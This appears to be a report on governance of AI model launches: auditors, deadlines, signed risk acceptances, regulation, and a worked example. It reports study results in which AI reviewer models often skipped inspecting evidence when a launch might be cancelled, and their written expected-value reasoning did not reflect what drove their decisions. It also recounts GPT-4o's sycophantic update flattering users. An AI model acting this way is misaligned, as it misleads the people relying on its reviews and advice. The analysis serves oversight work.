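The second and third columns of figures below come from a follow-up with 50 selected situations. Some were chosen because models had often skipped the evidence in them, so the rates would probably be higher in other situations.

| Model | Inspected a report when offered one | Follow-up, inspection free | Follow-up, inspection cost 60 points |
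|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 100% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 100% | 18% |

The models responded strongly to how bad a problem would be, but much less to how likely it was. When the stated chance of a problem rose from 10% to 70%, no model's inspection rate rose by more than 21 percentage points. Yet nearly all of them explained their choices in terms of expected gains and losses.

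The points show how far this is from a real calculation. Suppose an undiscovered problem always makes the launch fail, and a model that finds one always cancels. Inspection then saves 150 points times the chance of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. If inspection deducts 30 points, a model that decided by this calculation would always skip inspection at 10% and always inspect at 70%. A reviewer's written reasoning can therefore sound careful without describing what determined the decision.

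The possibility of cancellation also made some models less likely to inspect the evidence. When inspection was free and any problem found had to be fixed, o3 looked at the evidence 86% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the instructions added that the launch might be cancelled. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspected it every time in both versions. Once the models had seen a finding that called for a halt, they chose correctly in 88% to 100% of cases. But when GPT-5.5 and o3 proposed a partial remedy, they usually acknowledged the concern without resolving it, although the study's labels for this part were less reliable.

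Developers have since released stronger models, and scoring points in a written exercise differs from reviewing a real launch. The results still support making inspection compulsory. A company can require the reviewing model to open every blocking result and log that it did so. It can also keep the launch date out of the model's instructions, which the lead auditor should control. Unlike a human auditor, the model can review the same evidence twice without remembering the first reading, so it is easy to test whether mentioning the deadline changes its recommendation.

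Pressure from leadership could distort a model's review, and so could AI systems that help produce it. Anthropic expects that by the time AI can automate research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Its policy recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, because AI systems might have manipulated the material.

### The case for keeping a deadline

Deadlines also help people. The FDA's average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, making it available 14 months sooner saves nearly 1,200. Likewise, if an AI model can find flaws in hospital software, releasing it sooner may prevent attacks.

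Auditors can always name another useful test. In the example, the red team would need about 93 hours of attack to bring its chance of finding nothing down to 5%. Reducing it to 1% would take another 50 hours, and a further fivefold reduction would take 50 more. No stopping point is obviously right. A deadline determines when testing stops and makes auditors run their most useful tests first.

Executives are right to ask for an end date, but it is a mistake to let the date decide the result. The FDA promises to reach a decision by its deadline, but if its reviewers are late, the drug still can't go on sale. An AI developer could promise customers a decision by a certain day and set a rule in advance that the model won't go on general release if a blocking test is unfinished. The auditors then have to report on time, and the product team gains nothing by stalling until the deadline.

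### Protecting auditors who disagree

Setting acceptance bars in advance is the best protection against a reversed burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers had to defend a temperature limit they had worked out that same day, so NASA's managers could attack it as made up. A bar that both sides signed two weeks earlier is harder to dismiss. But bars don't stop people from downgrading findings, since somebody still has to judge how severe a new weakness is. A company that regularly misses its bars may also just start writing easier ones.

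Written overrides help with the second problem. The person who wants to launch a model that missed the bar signs a statement giving the original bar, the result and the reason for going ahead, and the company sends it to the board before the launch. This also deals with the failure in 1986, when the people at the top decided without knowing of the objection. Signing a statement does little to deter anyone if nobody reads it, so the board should see all the overrides together and review the bar itself if overrides become frequent.

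Auditors should report to someone outside the product team, but that isn't enough. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive is in charge of both safety and products, so a separate reporting line may only move the pressure up a level. Control over auditors' pay, promotion and dismissal matters more. A company could require a board committee's consent to dismiss an auditor during an audit or in the six months after one. That would delay some justified dismissals, but the company could suspend a suspected leaker's access in the meantime.

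The board can also be a better judge than the executives if its duties are different. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important concession the states obtained. But this duty does little good if the directors learn of problems late. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when its board's safety committee had learned of the summer's breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. A regular private meeting between the lead auditor and the committee would make it hard to keep such news from the directors. The auditor also wouldn't have to request a special meeting, which could look like rebellion.

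Anthropic has published detailed rules for protected reporting. Staff can report a possible breach of its scaling policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the recipients sits on the board. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. However, these are the company's own promises, and they cover only breaches of the policy, not an auditor's concern that the policy itself permits a reckless launch.

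California's AI safety law, SB 53, forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. That list doesn't include nonprofit evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells an outside auditor too much may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the government, even though the industry wants its auditors to be well informed.

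Publication rights protect outside reviewers in a similar way. Anthropic's external reviewers must keep certain secrets but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review. The company therefore risks public criticism if it replaces or obstructs an awkward reviewer, even though the report usually comes out too late to affect the launch.

If a company could adopt only two of these protections, it should set its release criteria in advance and require that the board be told of any override before launch. These measures cost almost nothing, and they work even if no employee is brave enough to object. Job protection and outside publication are still needed in case the leaders ignore their own rules.

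In the invented example, the product manager comes back on the last afternoon and asks the auditors to leave out the dissenting tester's view because the other five disagree with it, to describe the cyber bar as "substantially met", and to name one customer whom the model would harm. The lead auditor replies in writing that the dissent will stay, because the tester has pointed to a safeguard that nobody has attacked. The reply also says that the bar isn't "substantially met", because six hours is 15% of the 40 it requires, and that the auditors can't name a customer but the company's rules don't require them to.

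The auditor attaches the requests and replies to the page and sends it all to the chief technology officer. The product manager did nothing improper by asking, and one of the questions might have exposed a mistake. If the head of sales still wants a general release on the planned date, the rules allow a request for a formal risk acceptance, which would go out under the requester's name.

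## Accepting the remaining risk and reopening the decision

In the invented example, the head of sales asks for a general release. The chief technology officer refuses because the test results are consistent with up to 5,000 unauthorised actions a day at full traffic. The limited release that the auditors support carries less risk, but somebody still has to accept the remaining risk.

A company can also take on a risk without anyone deciding to. The launch date arrives, nobody has objected loudly enough, and the model goes out. An acceptance differs from this kind of silence because it records:

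- the person accepting the risk, who must have the authority to do so
- the harm that could happen, to whom and how often
- the reasons for going ahead anyway
- the conditions that have to hold
- the date on which the acceptance ends
- the events that reopen the decision before that date

The last two items are the easiest to leave out, but without them a decision made on ten days of evidence stays in force until something goes wrong. Signing a record does not make a model safer. Ziosi and colleagues exclude acceptance from their account of risk mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm.

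### How US agencies authorise a computer system

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, issued in 2018, sets out a procedure for accepting risk in US government computer systems. A senior manager called the authorising official receives a package containing the system's security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a list of known weaknesses with planned repairs. An agency may give this role to someone below its head. Staff can help analyse the package, but the official cannot delegate the decision to accept the risk.

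The official can authorise the system to operate, authorise security measures that several systems share, or refuse. An agency that wants to use a system that another agency has authorised can review the existing package and accept the risk to its own information by issuing an "authorisation to use". If the official refuses, the system does not go into service, or all activity stops if it is already running.

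An authorisation has terms and conditions and normally an end date. The official can bring that date forward if concern grows, or authorise only a short live test with few users, restricted functions and extra logging. The official can also withdraw an authorisation if the system's owner breaks the terms, for example by letting the monitoring lapse.

An agency with strong enough monitoring can drop the end date and have the official review the risk at set intervals instead. Events such as a breach can also require an immediate review. When assessors retest a repaired weakness, they add the new result without changing the original one.

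*Outpaced*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026), reports that people describe the procedure as ineffective, slow and duplicative. The Pentagon replaced its own version in September 2025 with a model built on automation and continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have the same trouble if it prepared a thick package for each one. It could instead keep the signature, the conditions and the end date, which fit on a page.

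### Senior approval for greater risks

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers accidents involving military equipment. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and a matrix combines the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk. The top severity category, "catastrophic", includes any death and any loss of at least $10 million. For example, a catastrophic hazard that will probably occur at some time in an item's life is a high risk, and one that is unlikely but possible is a serious risk.

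Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a risk's rating determines who must accept it. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to an executive at the level that oversees programme managers, and high risks go to the acquisition executive of the military service or of the whole department. The responsible official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. If accidents or user reports later show that the risk is higher than the engineers thought, the official responsible for the new level must accept it again.

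A user representative, from the command that will use the equipment or is responsible for the people exposed, must also formally agree to accept serious and high risks. The representative must be equal in rank to the person accepting the risk, which makes it harder for that person to pressure the representative.

This system depends on the military's risk matrix, which would work badly for the worst AI risks. The matrix puts a hazard that could kill one person in the same category, "catastrophic", as one that could kill 10,000. If engineers judge either hazard "improbable", which generally means a chance below one in a million, the risk is medium and the programme manager can accept it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than 10,000 times the military's threshold for its top category. An AI developer that adopted this system would need more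 severity categories at the top.

### How the AI developers compare

| | NIST procedure | MIL-STD-882E | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | One official, who cannot delegate it | A more senior person for a greater risk | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else must agree | Nobody | User representative, for serious and high risks | Nobody | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
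| When it ends | On a set date, or at regular reviews | When the risk or the system changes | No set date | No set date for a model, but a new Risk Report every three to six months |

Both developers meet the most basic requirement by naming somebody with authority. OpenAI's framework is looser than NIST's about delegation, because the chief executive can choose a designee for a particular launch. A company under pressure could pick the executive most likely to sign. Naming the person before testing, as the company in the example did, removes most of that temptation.

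Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires a more senior person to sign off as the risk grows, though both already require approval from near the top of the company. A bigger gap is that these approvals have no end date. Anthropic's executives must at least look at all its models again for its regular reports. OpenAI can reopen a decision at any time, but its framework sets no date for doing so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

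OpenAI considered a warning about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and still launched the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary training signal, which had been limiting this tendency. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning its answers tended to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

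Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version, and those users seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test before launch measured it, and nobody had told the testers to look for it.

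OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The numbers could not show whether the testers were right. More people may press thumbs-up when a model flatters them, so the high approval rate was partly a result of the fault.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own data that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, published the same week. In it, OpenAI blamed too much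 attention to short-term feedback but did not mention the testers' unease, which it disclosed a few days later.

Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured deception and hallucination (confidently stating things that are false) mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before its release. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

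OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later fits this promise, because the model's faults concerned reliability and honesty. Under the older practice, OpenAI might have put such results in a progress chart. This one case does not prove that the new rule caused the refusal, particularly after a summer of security incidents, but OpenAI did block a launch over a model's behaviour.

A written acceptance might have helped in April 2025, because somebody would have had to describe the risk. A concern such as "Some testers find the tone slightly off" is hard to weigh against a successful user trial. If OpenAI had asked what the worst version of that fault would do to a person in distress, it might have run the missing test. But the testers might have been unable to answer, and the company would then have launched anyway. In that case, a daily check of how the model answered people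 describing a crisis, or another trigger for reopening the decision that didn't depend on user approval, could have caught the problem before Sunday.

### Risks to people who never agreed

An executive can reasonably accept a risk to the company's own money. Releasing an AI model also puts other people at risk, such as a patient whose hospital is attacked with the model's help, or someone whose records a customer's agent deletes. These people did not agree to the release, gain little or nothing from it and usually do not know about the decision. "Accepting" is arguably the wrong word for this risk, because the executive is imposing it on others.

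A company's definition of risk can obscure harm to other people. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, with a safety guide that defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the first definition, a company might treat a stranger's injury mainly as a setback to its own plans.

As defenders of the current practice can point out, nobody could release anything if every affected person had to consent, and holding back a useful model also harms people who had no say. Drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them, but they follow traffic laws that other people made, and they carry insurance. It is therefore more useful to compare the current practice with the protections that replace consent in other risky activities.

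The military's user representative is one such protection, but it is imperfect because the representative speaks for a command, and the soldiers may disagree. No AI developer described here gives anyone outside the company a similar right to refuse on the public's behalf at an ordinary launch. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest, but its approval is required only in the marginal-risk case.

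Disclosure helps customers more than it helps third parties. A bank that reads about an agent's failure rate can decline to use it, much as an agency can refuse to grant an authorisation to use. But the bank's clients may never see the report, and a hospital cannot opt out of attacks by somebody else's model. Disclosure can still protect these third parties indirectly, because journalists, regulators and competitors can check what the developer has published.

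California and the European Union now require some of this disclosure. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they deploy a new model or substantially modify an existing one. In that report, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish their framework for managing these risks.

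The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The report has to explain why the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to a list of events that reopen the decision.

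| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| At release | Public report, with risk summaries from large developers | Report to the AI Office, and a public summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| After a serious incident | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
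| What the developer may leave out of public documents | Trade secrets, and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the concerns that justify the redaction allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they cannot judge whether it would have changed their minds. The EU's arrangement is stronger here because a regulator receives more information than the public does.

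The code also limits how long an assessment remains valid. In METR's template, which marks the duties it draws from the code, the developer repeats its full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one already assessed. The developer reassesses sooner if the model or the assumptions behind accepting its risk change. OpenAI's governance document, added in May 2026, covers model reports and incident response.

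These rules give elected governments a say, which is the nearest substitute for the consent of millions of people. So far, they have mostly required developers to explain their judgements and follow their own frameworks. Neither text sets a maximum acceptable risk, unlike aviation and nuclear rules. The US government went further when it forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, but its decision was not based on a published limit that the public or the company could have checked beforehand.

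Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes. It works best for an identifiable loss, such as records that a customer's agent deleted. The victim of a cyberattack would have much more trouble proving that the attacker used a particular model and would have failed without it. Courts also act after the harm, and a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets. SB 53's civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

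Outside reviewers can challenge an executive who understates a risk to strangers, but they cannot consent for those strangers either, because nobody elected them.

Together these protections make a reasonable case for letting an executive accept a risk of limited, reversible harm, because the company can find the people affected, compensate them and switch the model off. The case is much weaker for a catastrophe or for published weights, where neither compensation nor withdrawal works. For those, a limit set by a public authority would answer the objection better than approval by anyone inside the company.

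### The acceptance record in the example

To answer the dissenting tester, the chief technology officer holds the limited release back for one day while two testers try to get past the new block on security work. They find no way through. The officer then signs this record, and the company sends it to the board before any customer gets access:

> I accept the risk of releasing this model to vetted business customers, capped at 5% of expected traffic, or 50,000 tasks a day. I refuse the request for general release. The model missed the bars for unauthorised actions and cyber safeguards. The tests are consistent with up to 250 unauthorised actions a day, perhaps two or three of them serious, such as deleting customers' records. I am going ahead because we can switch the model off within an hour and the missing tests will finish before this acceptance ends. We estimate the cost of going ahead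 at $20.5 million, against $30 million for a delay, but both figures depend on a guess about the chance of a serious weakness. Engineers will keep the block on security work in place, a person will approve every payment, and staff will answer monitoring alerts day and night. Each customer has read the auditors' page and agreed in writing to take part. This acceptance ends 14 days after access opens. If nobody has signed a new one by then, customers go back to the previous model. The engineer on duty will withdraw the model immediately, without asking anyone, if staff confirm one serious unauthorised action; if they confirm 70 or more unauthorised actions in a day; if anyone finds a repeatable way past the cyber safeguards or the block on security work; if monitoring fails for more than 30 minutes; or if anyone changes the weights or safeguards without the lead auditor's written agreement.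 Only I or my named deputy can restore access, and only by signing a new record.

The missing tests take eight of the ten working days in the fourteen-day period, which leaves two for reading the results. The engineer can act alone to withdraw the model but not to restore it, because a mistaken withdrawal loses some sales, while a mistaken restoration could hurt somebody.

The bar of one in 1,000 allows about 50 actions a day in 50,000 tasks. Counts vary by chance, so a trigger at 50 would go off about every other day for a model exactly at the limit. The officer therefore set the trigger at 70. A model at the limit would reach 70 on about one day in 230, so the chance of a false alarm over the 14 days is 6%. A model that overstepped twice as often would reach 70 almost every day, or on about 88% of days if the monitors catch only 80% of the cases.

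The trigger for a single serious action is much stricter. If one unauthorised action in 100 is serious, a model that only just meets the bar would cause a serious case every two days at this level of traffic, and would almost certainly be off the market before the review. The company had agreed a bar for unauthorised actions overall without working out how many serious ones it would tolerate, so the officer has to choose a number for the record. An officer who thinks one is too few has to write down a larger number, which customers and the board will see.

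The customers' written agreement covers only the customers. If an agent deletes a bank's records, the bank's clients also suffer, though they didn't sign it. To address this, the officer keeps the release small, stops it after the first serious case and pays for the damage. Having a person approve each payment also helps, but people get tired and approve payments without checking them. The Department of Defense ranks procedures and training last among ways to reduce a hazard, and advises against relying on them alone for the most severe hazards.

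By the fourteenth day, customers may have run 700,000 tasks, more than 200 times the number of test runs needed to meet the bar. These tasks will be good evidence about vetted businesses using a model that does no security work, but much weaker evidence about the general public or attackers who could not get an account. If the remaining tests meet both bars and no trigger has occurred, the officer can consider a general release, but that release will need a new record with its own risk, conditions and end date.
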